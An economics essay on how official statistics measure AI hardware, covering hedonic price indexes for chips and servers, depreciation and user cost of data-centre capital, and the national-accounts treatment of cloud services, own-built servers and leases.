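Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, showed how inaccurate a matched-model index can be. They used Intel's price lists from 2000 to 2013 to study desktop microprocessors, the general-purpose chips at the centre of a computer. From 2009 to 2013, BLS's official producer price index for microprocessors fell by 6 percent a year, while their preferred hedonic index fell by 42 percent a year. Over those four years, the price of computing performance that initially cost $100 fell to about $78 on the official index and about $11 on theirs.

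The cause was a change in Intel's price lists. Intel cut the list price of every chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20 percent of the chips it introduced between 2010 and 2012. Byrne and his co-authors could not tell whether Intel had really stopped cutting prices or had begun to give large customers private discounts. In either case, the old chips' list prices could no longer be used to infer the new chips' quality. They therefore used only the prices from each chip's first year on sale.

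Official chip price indexes can be checked without a regression. The average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no slowdown at the end, and each generation was faster than the last. Quality-adjusted prices must therefore have fallen by more than 11 percent a year, so an official decline of 6 percent was too slow.

The result depends on how one measures quality. Byrne and colleagues used scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times chips on standard tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. When they instead used technical specifications such as clock speed, number of cores and on-chip memory, their index fell more slowly after 2004, much as the official one did. Clock speeds stopped rising around then because the chips ran too hot, but Intel kept improving performance in other ways, and SPEC scores still rose by about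 29 percent a year. The economist Kenneth Flamm was sceptical about hidden discounts because he found no break in the relationship between Intel's list prices and retail prices. Byrne and colleagues replied that retail prices are weak evidence of what the largest buyers pay.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable index for AI chips. The market for them has one dominant seller, private contracts, and performance gains that a single specification doesn't capture, all of which caused trouble in Intel's case. A shortage adds another problem, because a seller whose whole output is already sold has no reason to discount last year's model.

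### What the agencies use now

BLS has since changed its method for microprocessors, starting with desktop chips in January 2018 (*PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes*). By January 2024 the method also covered notebook and server microprocessors. That month, according to *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors*, BLS added a correction for a bias that arises from working in logarithms. The correction multiplies e^d by a ratio calculated from the equation's errors in the two years. If the equation shows a 10 percent price fall and the ratio is 1.01, the index falls by 9.1 percent.

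The notice covers microprocessors but not AI accelerators such as Nvidia's. Highfill and colleagues looked at dozens of semiconductor categories in US trade data and concluded that none could be used directly to measure AI chips.

BEA pioneered quality-adjusted price indexes for complete computers. In 1985 it introduced hedonic indexes, developed with IBM, for processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives. BLS began publishing quality-adjusted producer prices for computers in 1991, and these eventually replaced BEA's indexes because BLS had larger samples, more frequent data and more precise hedonic functions. Also in 1991, BEA built a separate index for imported computers, which it used both for imports and for the imported computers counted in investment.

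BEA returned to technology prices in 2018, improving its indexes for software, medical scanners and communications equipment. Strassner and Wasshausen report the effect on the average annual change in each index.

| BEA price index | Period | Old index, % a year | New index, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged software | 2007–2017 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Custom and in-house software | 1997–2017 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
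| Electromedical equipment | 2002–2017 | −0.4 | −4.7 |
| Communications equipment | 2002–2017 | −4.9 | −8.6 |

Every revision made measured prices fall faster. This is a reason to expect the same bias in computer prices, though it does not prove one. Computers were not among the products BEA revised, and the notable price-index changes it announced for its 2026 annual update do not include computing equipment either. BEA is willing to abandon a poor source, however. In the same update, it replaced the consumer price index for legal services, which BLS had mostly stopped publishing, because recent values were erratic and other data did not support them.

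### Server and memory prices, 2024 to 2026

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes the official series in its public database, FRED. *Producer Price Index by Industry* covers servers made in the United States, and *Private fixed investment, chained price index*, which also has a quarterly version, covers business purchases of computers. *Imports of goods* includes BEA's index for imported computers and parts. *Import Price Index (End Use)* includes BLS's import prices, with a separate series for computer accessories. The last row of the table comes from the FRED Blog's *AI investment and semiconductor prices*.

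| Price index | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers made in the US (BLS) | 98.5, Jan 2024 | 99.8, May 2026 | +1.3% |
| Business investment in computers (BEA) | 102.1, 2024 average | 107.8, Q1 2026 | +5.5% |
| Imported computers and parts (BEA) | 89.5, Q1 2024 | 97.0, Q1 2026 | +8.3% |
| Imported computer accessories (BLS) | 47.0, Feb 2026 | 57.9, Jun 2026 | +23% |
| Imported computers and parts, without semiconductors (BLS) | 49.4, Jun 2026 | 54.1, Oct 2026 | +9.5% |
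| US-made semiconductors and components (BLS) | 61.6, Jan 2026 | 73.1, May 2026 | +19% |

These indexes barely moved until the end of 2025. BEA's index for business computers rose 0.3 percent in 2024 and 1.6 percent in 2025, while data centres were filling with much faster chips. It then rose 3.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 alone, and the index for imported computers and parts rose 5.2 percent. In February, import prices for capital goods as a whole had their largest monthly increase since BLS began the monthly series in 1988, with computers and chips among the main causes.

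Much of the 2026 rise is a true price increase. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. It also reports that AI-linked price increases, including those for software, have been large enough to raise headline inflation. A matched-model index handles this case well because the same memory chip now costs more.

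The server index stood at exactly 99.761 in every month from October 2025 to May 2026, while component prices rose by almost a fifth. An index that does not change for eight months probably rests on very few reports, or on list prices that the makers did not update. The server index fell by about 18 percent a year between the end of 2004 and the end of 2009 and by about 5 percent a year over the next decade, but by May 2026 it was 19 percent higher than in December 2019. Taken literally, this means that a server of given quality became more expensive during the fastest improvement in AI hardware on record.

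Other official series differ from one another. BLS's import price index for the computer-manufacturing industry, in FRED's *Import Price Index (NAICS)*, went from 100.0 in December 2025 to only 100.2 in April 2026, although the index for imported accessories rose 12 percent between February and April. The two indexes group products differently, and the accessories index may include more memory and other parts. Official data could therefore be used to support either no change or a sharp rise in the price of AI servers in early 2026.

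### Price per FLOP as a measure of quality

AI analysts often adjust for quality by dividing a chip's price by its speed in FLOP per second. This is a hedonic index with speed as its only characteristic. It assumes that a chip with twice the speed is worth exactly twice as much and that nothing else about the chip affects its value.

The clearest objection to a price index based only on calculating speed is that it ignores memory. Nvidia's H100 does about 3.2 times as many calculations per second as the earlier A100 in the 16-bit number format common in AI work. But it reads data from memory only about 1.6 times as fast, and both chips have 80 gigabytes of memory in their usual data-centre versions. If the A100 cost $15,000 and the H100 $30,000 (illustrative prices), the price per unit of calculating speed would fall by 37 percent, while the price per unit of memory bandwidth would rise by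 22 percent. In inference, the chip must read much of the model from memory to produce each token, so bandwidth often limits speed and extra calculating speed goes unused. In training, calculating speed and the connections between chips tend to matter more. The measured price change between the two chips can therefore differ between inference and training.

The direction of the longer trend is less doubtful. In a Federal Reserve note, Soto and colleagues chart Epoch AI's data on leading AI chips, which show the cost per unit of both speed and memory bandwidth falling steeply from one release to the next. However, the chart orders chips by release date, so it does not track what buyers later paid for a given chip. They also describe high-bandwidth memory as a growing constraint.

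Nvidia keeps improving the software that runs its chips, so an H100 bought in 2024 did more work than an identical one bought in 2022. A price per FLOP and a matched-model index both treat them as the same product. MLPerf, a set of industry tests that time hardware on standard AI models, would capture the improvement and could be used as SPEC scores were for microprocessors.

Energy efficiency is worth most to buyers who cannot get more electricity. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the building, electrical systems and cooling for one $3 million rack cost $1.15 million. A new rack that does twice the work on the same power saves its owner from buying all three for a second rack, and it may be the only way to expand if the local grid has no capacity left. Two chips with the same price per FLOP can therefore be worth very different amounts. A hedonic equation can include calculations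 per watt, but the coefficient will reflect the average buyer and overstate the value of efficiency to firms with plenty of power.

Price per FLOP is too crude to use as a deflator, but it is still good evidence that the official indexes were too high up to 2025. Cost per unit of speed and cost per unit of bandwidth both fell, while BEA's index for business computers rose slightly. The 30 percent fall in the opening example is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure for AI servers.

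### Why GDP hardly changes and the capital stock does

Most servers in the United States are imported, so an error in their price index affects both real investment and real imports, and the two effects offset each other in GDP. The same error would distort GDP badly if American factories made the servers. Suppose the country buys $100 billion of foreign servers in one year and $150 billion in the next. If prices fall by 2 percent, real investment and real imports in the second year are both $153 billion. If prices fall by 30 percent, both are $214 billion. Imports are subtracted from GDP, so the servers' net contribution is zero in either case.

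The two errors cancel only if BEA uses the same price index on both sides, as it did with its 1991 index for imported computers. If it deflated investment with an index that fell by 2 percent and imports with one that fell by 30 percent, real GDP in the example would be $61 billion too low. In the first quarter of 2026, the published index for imported computers rose by 1.8 percentage points more than the one for business investment. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the import index includes laptops for households and the investment index includes American-made machines. Computer imports ran at an annual rate of $436 billion in late 2025, according to FRED's *Imports of goods*, so if the whole difference were an error, it would change annualised GDP growth for the first quarter by about 0.1 percentage points.

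Errors in computer prices have only a small effect on measured GDP growth through domestic production. Business investment in computers was running at $384 billion a year in early 2026, and Furman assumes that about 90 percent of spending on computers goes abroad. If spending grew by 50 percent and prices fell by 30 percent instead of the recorded 2 percent, the error in the domestic tenth would lower measured GDP growth by roughly 0.03 percentage points. Byrne and colleagues similarly concluded that their much faster-falling price index for microprocessors would have changed real GDP growth little, because most chips are intermediate inputs and net trade in them was small.

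The cancelling would stop if BEA began to record Nvidia's foreign sales as exports. Epoch AI's estimate of a gap of 0.3 points a year is in current dollars. If quality-adjusted chip prices fell by 30 percent a year, the missing exports would be growing much faster in real terms, and the gap calculated from the same dollar figures would be roughly 0.5 points.

Measures of domestic demand include investment in servers without subtracting imports, so imports do not offset an error in the price index for servers. One such measure is real final sales to domestic purchasers, which many economists prefer to GDP as a guide to the economy's momentum. In the example with 50 percent growth, the wrong index would lower growth in this measure by about a third of a percentage point.

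An error in the price index carries over in full to the capital stock and accumulates there, because a server adds to productive capacity wherever it was made. Suppose a country spends $100 billion on servers in the first year, $150 billion in the second and $225 billion in the third. Before any allowance for ageing, and in first-year prices, the stock at the end is $487 billion if prices fall by 2 percent a year and $773 billion, or 59 percent more, if they fall by 30 percent. If prices actually fell by 30 percent, growth accountants who use the lower figure attribute too little growth to capital and too much to total factor productivity.

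## From spending to capital services

A server that a company bought three years ago is still part of the country's capital, but it counts for less than a new one, so statisticians cannot simply add up past purchases. They use the perpetual inventory method, which takes last year's stock of capital, subtracts depreciation and adds new investment. Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2022), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Capital and MFP Measurement to Asset Depreciation Patterns*, a draft paper by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, give the formula that BEA uses for most assets:

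stock = last year's stock × (1 − depreciation rate) + this year's investment × (1 − half the depreciation rate)

New purchases lose only half a year's depreciation because firms make them throughout the year. All the amounts are in constant prices.

Suppose a country's spending on servers rises for three years and then levels off, while prices stay the same and the depreciation rate is 25 percent. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

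| Year | Investment | Depreciation | Net investment | Stock at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 150.0 | 40.6 | 109.4 | 196.9 |
| 3 | 225.0 | 77.3 | 147.7 | 344.5 |
| 4 | 225.0 | 114.3 | 110.7 | 455.3 |
| 5 | 225.0 | 141.9 | 83.1 | 538.3 |

### Weighting by user cost

A million dollars' worth of servers contributes more to this year's production than a million dollars' worth of office building, because the servers have to earn back their cost in a few years and the building has decades. This is why BLS weights assets by user cost. Most firms own their equipment, so there is usually no actual rent to observe, and BLS calculates what an owner would have to charge to break even:

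user cost = asset price × (rate of return + depreciation rate − rate of price change)

The rate of return is what the owner could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. Depreciation is the value the asset loses as it ages. When the price of new assets of the same quality falls, the owner's existing assets also lose value, which adds to the cost.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs roughly $8.2 billion. The computing equipment costs about $5.6 billion, the data-centre facility $2.2 billion and extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion.

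Suppose the rate of return is 5 percent. Equipment depreciates by 25 percent a year and its price falls by 10 percent, so its user cost is 5 + 25 + 10, or 40 percent of its value. Structures depreciate by 3 percent and their price rises by 2 percent, so their user cost is 6 percent. The equipment then provides $2.24 billion of capital services a year and the structures $0.16 billion. Equipment is 68 percent of the campus's value but 93 percent of its services.

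The weights affect measured growth. If the stock of equipment grew by 30 percent in a year and the stock of structures by 5 percent, the campus's capital would grow by 22 percent when weighted by value and by 28 percent when weighted by user cost.

Official rates lead to a similar result. BEA depreciates office buildings by 2.47 percent a year and electrical transmission and distribution equipment by 5 percent. For computers, it uses a schedule based on resale prices instead of a single rate. In an older BEA table, *Depreciation Schedules for Autos, Computers, and Computer Peripherals*, a mainframe (a large central computer) installed between 1980 and 1994 kept 30 percent of its value after four years, an average loss of 26 percent a year. BEA's price index for business computers rose by about 1 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. With these rates for equipment, the same 5 percent return and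 a 2 percent price rise for structures, equipment provides 92 percent of the campus's services. With the table's slower schedule for personal computers, it provides about 85 percent.

The rate of return is harder to find. One method takes it from financial markets. BLS instead calculates the rate that makes the user costs of an industry's assets add up to the industry's capital income. Pionnier and colleagues compared the two methods for the US private sector from 1998 to 2019. Capital services grew by 2.8 percent a year with a rate based on bond yields and inflation, and by 2.4 percent with the higher rate calculated from capital income. A higher return gives more weight to long-lived assets, whose stocks tend to grow more slowly. On the campus, raising the return from 5 to 15 percent would lower the equipment's share of services from 93 to 87 percent.

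Rental prices for AI servers suggest that the formula gives these machines too little weight. Carpinelli and colleagues found that three cloud companies' posted prices for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips in October 2025 came to between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. The rack cost $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the data centre. At the illustrative rates, its user cost would be about $1.3 million a year, and electricity, maintenance and other running costs add $0.19 million. The posted rents are four to seven times the total of these annual costs.

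Some of this gap comes from discounts for large customers, racks that stand idle or fail, and the cloud company's spending on software and staff. The rest is probably a premium due to shortage, which the formula leaves out because it assumes competition. BLS's method counts this extra income but spreads it over all the industry's assets through the common rate of return. Buildings and ordinary computers therefore receive some of the weight that belongs to AI servers.

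### How long AI chips last

An AI chip loses value through physical decay, which reduces the work it does, usually because it fails. It also loses value through obsolescence, when it does as much work as before but that work is worth less because newer chips do it more cheaply. An H100 that still runs after four years does as many calculations per second as when it was new, although it may earn much less.

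In the user cost formula, obsolescence appears mainly as a falling price for new equipment of a given quality, and the depreciation rate covers decay and the approaching end of the machine's life. With the illustrative rates of 25 percent for depreciation and 10 percent for the price decline, a server loses about a third of its value in a year. If the official price index does not fall when chips improve, the 10 percent drops out, and the measured user cost is 30 percent of the equipment's value instead of 40. BEA's depreciation schedule for mainframes does not make up for this, because it excludes price changes from the fall in value with age. Raising the depreciation rate to include obsolescence would help only while the price index is wrong. If the index later improved, the accounts would count obsolescence twice.

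The official estimates of service lives are old. BLS (2017) lists an average life of five years for mainframes, personal computers and storage devices. It has no separate entry for AI chips. BLS assumes that equipment loses efficiency slowly at first and faster later. Its formula implies that a machine with a life of exactly five years provides 89 percent of its original services after one year, 57 percent after three and 33 percent after four. This pattern fits a machine that wears out gradually, but a chip usually works at full speed until it fails or its owner replaces it.

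Companies choose how many years to depreciate their equipment over in their own accounts. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), Amazon shortened the life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five in early 2025, citing faster technological development, especially in AI. The cloud company CoreWeave kept a six-year life for its AI chips, pointing to new contracts it had signed for older ones. If a company spreads the cost evenly, depreciation on a $300,000 server is $50,000 a year over six years and $60,000 a year over five. Amazon's change lowered its reported profits but did not affect official depreciation, which BEA calculates from its own schedules.

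Some analysts think even five years is too long. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that heat and electrical stress wear chips out and that competition makes them obsolete well before the end of their accounting lives. It notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as the H100.

However, a faster new chip does not by itself make an old one worthless. The owner has already paid for the old chip and will keep it running as long as its rent covers its running costs. If its rent fell by 90 percent, the rack in Carpinelli and colleagues' example would still earn at least $660,000 a year, more than three times its running costs of $190,000. Carpinelli and colleagues also expect owners to move older chips to less demanding work.

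A shortage of electricity weakens this argument, because an old chip may use power that a new one could use better. But the gain per kilowatt is smaller than the gain per chip. Van Nieuwerburgh puts a 72-chip rack of the GB300, the GB200's successor, at roughly 142 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip, while an eight-chip H100 server draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. If the GB200 needs about as much power as the GB300, it is four to five times as fast as an H100 but does only about three times the work per kilowatt. That is still a strong reason to replace H100s where a company cannot get more power.

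Resale prices would settle much of the dispute, but public figures cover mainly ordinary computers. The Sacramento County Assessor's *2025 Schedule of Percentages Applied to Historical Costs in Estimating Non-Production* (2025) uses market data to value business computers for property tax. Computers bought in 2022 kept 24 to 30 percent of their original cost. The illustrative rates give 31 percent after three years, so they are reasonable for office machines. AI chips could have lost value more slowly during the shortage and could lose it much faster if the shortage ended.

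The assumed life of assets has a large effect on the level of the capital stock but often little effect on its growth. Pionnier and colleagues recalculated US capital services for 1997 to 2019 with the depreciation rates of Canada, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, which all assume that computers lose value 20 to 40 percent faster than American statisticians assume. Capital services grew between 2.7 and 3.0 percent a year, compared with 2.9 percent at American rates. But the test left out investment in computers, because BEA does not use a constant depreciation rate for them, and it covered a period without an investment surge like the current one.

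The choice of depreciation rate matters more in a boom, and most when the boom ends. If the rate in the table above were 40 percent instead of 25, the stock of servers would grow by 67 percent instead of 75 in the third year, and by 24 percent instead of 32 in the fourth, when spending levels off. If spending stopped, the stock would shrink by 40 percent a year instead of 25.

### Equipment that stands idle

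The perpetual inventory method does not measure whether a machine is running. Pionnier and colleagues make the usual assumption that an asset's services are proportional to its stock, and ignore changes in how intensively firms use it. A server that counts as investment therefore adds to measured capital services even if its data centre has no electricity or no customers. A half-built data centre is also in the capital stock, because BEA counts construction work as it is done.

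If the 200-megawatt campus waited a year for its grid connection, the accounts would record up to $2.4 billion of capital services that nobody received. Growth accounting would show more capital without more output, so measured total factor productivity would fall. When the power arrived, output would rise without new capital, and measured productivity would recover.

Suppose $200 billion of servers were idle. At a user cost of 40 percent, counting them as in use would add $80 billion of capital services that they did not provide, or about 0.24 percent of a $34 trillion economy. Measured productivity growth would be roughly 0.24 percentage points too low in the year the servers entered the capital stock and too high by the same amount in the year they were put to use. That error is large compared with normal productivity growth of 0.6 or 0.7 percent a year.

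Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that existing AI data centres were running close to full capacity and could not meet demand. This is good evidence that there were enough customers then, but it covers only data centres that were already open. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that securing grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years, so a delay between delivery and use is more likely to come from the power supply than from a lack of customers.

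### Gross and net product

According to an article from Columbia Business School, GDP counts investment as soon as it happens, whether or not anyone ever uses the capital productively, while companies spread the cost over several years. Net domestic product is closer to the companies' approach because it subtracts depreciation.

The gap between GDP and net domestic product is large for assets that last only a few years. At the illustrative rates, the campus provides $2.4 billion of capital services a year. Of this, $1.48 billion covers depreciation, $0.51 billion covers the fall in the equipment's price, net of a small gain on the structures, and $0.41 billion is the owner's return. If customers pay $2.4 billion as final users, GDP includes all of it, while net domestic product, which subtracts depreciation, includes $0.92 billion.

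Even net domestic product overstates the income from the campus. BEA calculates depreciation as a quantity and multiplies it by the asset's current price, which leaves out losses from falling equipment prices. An owner who wanted to preserve the campus's value could spend only the $0.41 billion, about a sixth of the gross amount. By comparison, the owner's return on a building with the structures' rates is five-sixths of the user cost.

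Gross investment also doesn't show when a boom is ending. In the table above, it stays at $225 billion from the third year to the fifth, while net investment falls from $148 billion to $83 billion. If spending stayed flat, net investment would eventually reach zero, and all $225 billion would go to replacing old servers. Buying imported servers adds nothing to GDP, but their depreciation lowers net domestic product in later years. They raise net domestic product only if the computing they produce is worth more than the depreciation.

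Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and that investment, including early spending on later projects, will total about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63 percent of GDP a year, more than the 2.4 percent that went into railways between 1865 and 1890.

The AI build-out would be larger each year than the railway build-out, but because of depreciation it would leave less capital per dollar spent. If the $10.3 trillion were spent evenly over the eight years, in the same split between equipment and structures as on the campus, about 55 percent of it would remain at the end of 2032 at the illustrative depreciation rates, before any fall in prices. BEA depreciates railway structures other than track by 1.76 percent a year. At that rate, about 81 percent of the spending on such structures over 25 years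 would remain at the end.

Net figures are also less certain because they depend on assumptions about how long assets last. Pionnier and colleagues put 2019 depreciation, excluding computers and cars, at 14.2 percent of US private value added. With Canadian depreciation rates, it would have been 15.9 percent. Most of the difference comes from buildings, and official statisticians have much less evidence about AI servers than about buildings.

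### Information technology in the production account

BEA and BLS combine their data in a joint account that splits growth by industry and type of capital. It is more useful for studying AI than BLS's main productivity release because it separates computer hardware from other information processing equipment. BEA (2026) published the latest version in April, covering 1997 to 2024. The table shows contributions to the average yearly growth of the whole economy, in percentage points.

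| Source of growth | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Communications equipment | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Research and development | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Other capital | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Total growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |

Over the whole period, computers and communications equipment contributed 0.22 points a year, nearly a tenth of growth. Their contribution fell by more than half after 2021, just as companies began to buy large numbers of AI chips. Software and R&D contributed more after 2021, so the combined contribution of all four types of technology capital rose slightly, from 0.54 points to 0.63.

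The fall in hardware's contribution is weak evidence that AI equipment did not matter, partly because the account ends too early. Carpinelli and colleagues report that real investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. The technology boom of the late 1990s also raises the average for the earlier period.

The price index probably explains some of the fall too. If computers account for half a percent of national income, a contribution of 0.04 points means their services grew 8 percent a year. If errors in the price index left out another 20 percentage points of growth, the true contribution would be 0.14 points, about the average for 1997 to 2021. Correcting price errors in the earlier years would raise that average too, so some of the decline might remain.

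BEA also looked at 11 industries that use AI heavily, according to business surveys. Productivity grew faster in nine of them than in the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. BEA does not claim that AI was the cause, and several of the industries, such as software publishing and computer systems design, are technology businesses that had other reasons to grow quickly.

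## Cloud services and who owns the capital

The joint BEA and BLS account credits each industry with the capital it owns. When a company rents computing from a cloud provider instead of buying servers, the servers count as capital in the provider's industry. If nothing else changes, GDP stays the same, but capital, value added and labour productivity change in both industries.

### Buying a server and renting one

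Suppose an engineering firm with five employees sells $500,000 of design work a year to foreign customers and pays $300,000 in wages. It needs one $300,000 server. At the illustrative user cost of 40 percent, the server provides $120,000 of capital services a year, and it uses $20,000 of electricity. If the firm rents computing instead, a cloud company buys an identical server and charges the firm $140,000 a year, which covers both costs. For simplicity, the cloud company has no staff.

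| | Engineering firm, if it buys | Engineering firm, if it rents | Cloud company, if the firm rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 500 | 500 | 140 |
| Intermediate inputs | 20 | 140 | 20 |
| Value added | 480 | 360 | 120 |
| Wages | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Gross operating surplus | 180 | 60 | 120 |

On the production route, the electricity company adds another $20,000 of value, so the total is $500,000 in either case. The spending route counts only the $500,000 of exports, because the rent is not final spending. The income route adds $300,000 of wages, $180,000 of surplus and the $20,000 earned at the electricity company. The purchase of the server also has the same effect on GDP whichever company is the buyer.

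The industry figures change a great deal. If the engineering firm switches from owning to renting, its value added per employee falls from $96,000 to $72,000, although its employees do the same work. Its total factor productivity does not change, because its value added and its capital services both fall by $120,000. Both rise by the same amount in the cloud industry. ONS, Britain's national statistics office, explains in *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026) that a business with its own data centre earns no explicit income from it but has lower costs, and therefore higher value added.

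In a shortage, renting shifts more value added than capital services from the customer to the cloud company. If the cloud company could charge $200,000, the engineering firm's value added would fall by a further $60,000 and the cloud company's would rise by the same amount, even though the same server would be doing the same work.

Total capital stays the same only if each rented server replaces one owned server, but cloud companies share machines among customers. Suppose ten firms each own a server and use it a fifth of the time. A cloud company that keeps its machines 60 percent busy could do all their work with four servers. Investment would be $1.2 million instead of $3 million for the same computing. Because the perpetual inventory method does not account for how busy machines are, the gain would appear as higher total factor productivity.

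Sharing servers through the cloud probably explains part of the weakness in computer investment before the AI boom. *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity* (Niebel and Schomburg, 2024) names the move to the cloud as one possible cause of the decline in total IT investment. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) cites market research showing that the value of servers sold to US firms fell by 11 percent a year from 2004 to 2016. Virtual machines are simulated computers that share one physical server, and the number per server rose by nearly 12 percent a year from 2007 to 2013.

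Whether a rental counts directly in GDP depends on the customer. Carpinelli and colleagues give the examples of a defence department that runs its models on Microsoft's cloud, which is government consumption, and a foreign firm that uses Google's American data centres, which is an export. A car maker that uses AI on its production line is buying an intermediate input, which GDP does not count directly. An AI company that rents computing to train a model is making an investment, because training is R&D.

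The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a late draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, describes cloud services as mainly an intermediate input. Carpinelli and colleagues assume instead that a large share of computing and AI services goes to final users, since few ordinary firms had yet adopted AI. They know of no data on the split between intermediate and final use. The draft chapter recommends more detailed product categories for cloud services, because the move from buying to renting makes it harder to measure how much computing contributes to growth.

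### Servers that cloud companies build for themselves

Some cloud companies buy chips and other parts and build their own servers. Suppose a company spends $200,000 on imported parts, $30,000 on wages for the staff who design and assemble the server, and $10,000 on other domestic inputs. The server counts as $240,000 of own-account investment, although a server maker would charge $300,000 for it. GDP rises by $40,000, the investment minus the imported parts.

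If statisticians miss the server, they will still subtract the $200,000 of imported parts, so GDP will be $240,000 too low. GDI will be too low by the same amount if its compilers also miss the server, because the value of an asset made for own use belongs in the gross operating surplus of the industry that makes it, as Highfill and colleagues explain.

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel suspected that US companies were building their own computing equipment on a large scale. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose by 21 percent a year from 2010 to 2015, to about $50 billion, while investment in information technology equipment stayed weak in the official statistics. BEA's tables of what each industry buys and makes showed that the software, telecommunications and computer services industries used $58.6 billion of computer and electronic products as intermediate inputs in 2015. The tables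 did not show those industries selling finished electronics, so Byrne and colleagues concluded that the companies were turning the parts into equipment for their own use.

They assumed that the finished equipment was worth as much as its parts. On that assumption, the missing investment was 0.32 percent of GDP in 2015. Including it would have raised annual growth from 2007 to 2015 by about 2 percentage points for nominal equipment investment, but by only 0.03 points for nominal GDP. A footnote puts the addition to 2015 GDP at $117 billion, twice the figure in the text, but only the lower figure matches the 0.32 percent.

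The authors call their assumption conservative because finished computers are worth much more than their parts. But the $58.6 billion cannot all be cloud companies' servers, since it is more than the largest of those companies spent on all their capital, including buildings. Some of it was probably spare parts, which are true intermediate inputs. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a gap existed but poor evidence of its size, and it predates the AI boom. *Weak ICT Investment in Canada and the United States* (2018) also attributes part of the slowdown in both countries to servers that cloud companies built and statisticians did not count.

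Valuing servers at cost creates another problem even when statisticians find them. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000. If a cloud company designs an equally good chip and pays the same contractors $10,000 to make it, its equipment investment is $30,000 lower for the same computing power. The design work adds some investment, which the United Nations draft lets countries record as either equipment or R&D. Google designs its own AI chips with Broadcom, so measured investment could slow as such chips replace Nvidia's, even if computing capacity keeps growing at the same rate.

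*Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing* warns that own-account equipment may be hard to find in company financial statements and suggests asking cloud companies about it directly in surveys. The guidance is a consultation draft from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, the group of international organisations responsible for the SNA.

### Cloud price indexes

The price index for cloud services affects measures of both the renter's real inputs and the cloud company's real output. Suppose cloud services make up 5 percent of an industry's costs and their price falls by 10 percent a year, but the official index stays flat. Measured growth in the industry's cloud inputs will be about 11 percentage points too low, and its measured total factor productivity growth will be about half a point too high. Measured output growth in the cloud industry will also be about 11 points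 too low. The errors cancel in total GDP unless the customers are final users, such as governments or foreign firms.

Byrne, Corrado and Sichel built some of the first indexes of cloud prices. They used web pages saved by the Internet Archive to collect the prices that Amazon, the largest provider, posted from 2009 to 2016. For rented virtual machines, they estimated hedonic equations with processor power, memory and storage as the main characteristics. The quality-adjusted price fell by about 7 percent a year over the whole period, by 5 percent a year up to the end of 2013 and by 10.5 percent a year from 2014, when Microsoft also began to post its prices. Database prices fell by about 11 percent a year and storage prices by about 17 percent.

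The largest fall for virtual machines, 28 percent, came in the first quarter of 2014, when Amazon introduced a new range. The new machines cost about as much as the old ones but were much better, so posted prices barely reflected the improvement. Byrne and colleagues did not know how many customers bought each type, so they gave every type equal weight. Posted prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

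BLS's price index for data processing and hosting mostly rose after 2016, while research using hedonic indexes showed cloud prices falling. BEA (2023) therefore announced a new index for data from the first quarter of 2016 onward. It gives equal weight to BLS's index and to a quality-adjusted cloud index from 451 Research, a market research firm. If BLS's index rises by 2 percent in a year and the 451 Research index falls by 10 percent, BEA's index falls by about 4 percent. The change affects GDP mainly through governments and non-profit organisations, because BEA values their services at cost, including the cost of the cloud services they buy.

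The combined index is an improvement, but half of it still comes from the source that BEA considered inaccurate. BLS has acknowledged that its method ignored improvements in processors, memory and storage. When a new cloud service replaced an old one, BLS assumed that the price had changed by the average for similar products. It has developed hedonic models to correct this. The working group's draft recommends taking a large customer's bill and asking the provider what the same services would cost now. This captures discounts, but like other matched-model methods, it misses the gain from a better chip unless the old chip's rental price falls.

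### Leases, special-purpose vehicles and leasebacks

National accounts record a server as an asset of its economic owner, who may not be its legal owner. ONS defines the economic owner as the party entitled to the benefits of using an asset because it accepts the risks. Under an operating lease, the legal owner keeps the risks and records the asset, but under a financial lease it passes the risks to the user, who records the asset instead.

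Suppose a firm leases a $300,000 server for five years at $69,300 a year, which repays the full price with 5 percent interest. Under a financial lease, the firm records $300,000 of investment and a $300,000 loan. Its first payment consists of $15,000 of interest and $54,300 of repayment, neither of which is an intermediate input. Under an operating lease with the same payments, the whole payment would be an intermediate input, so the firm's value added would be $69,300 lower. The leasing company would record the investment. GDP would be the same if both companies were in the same country.

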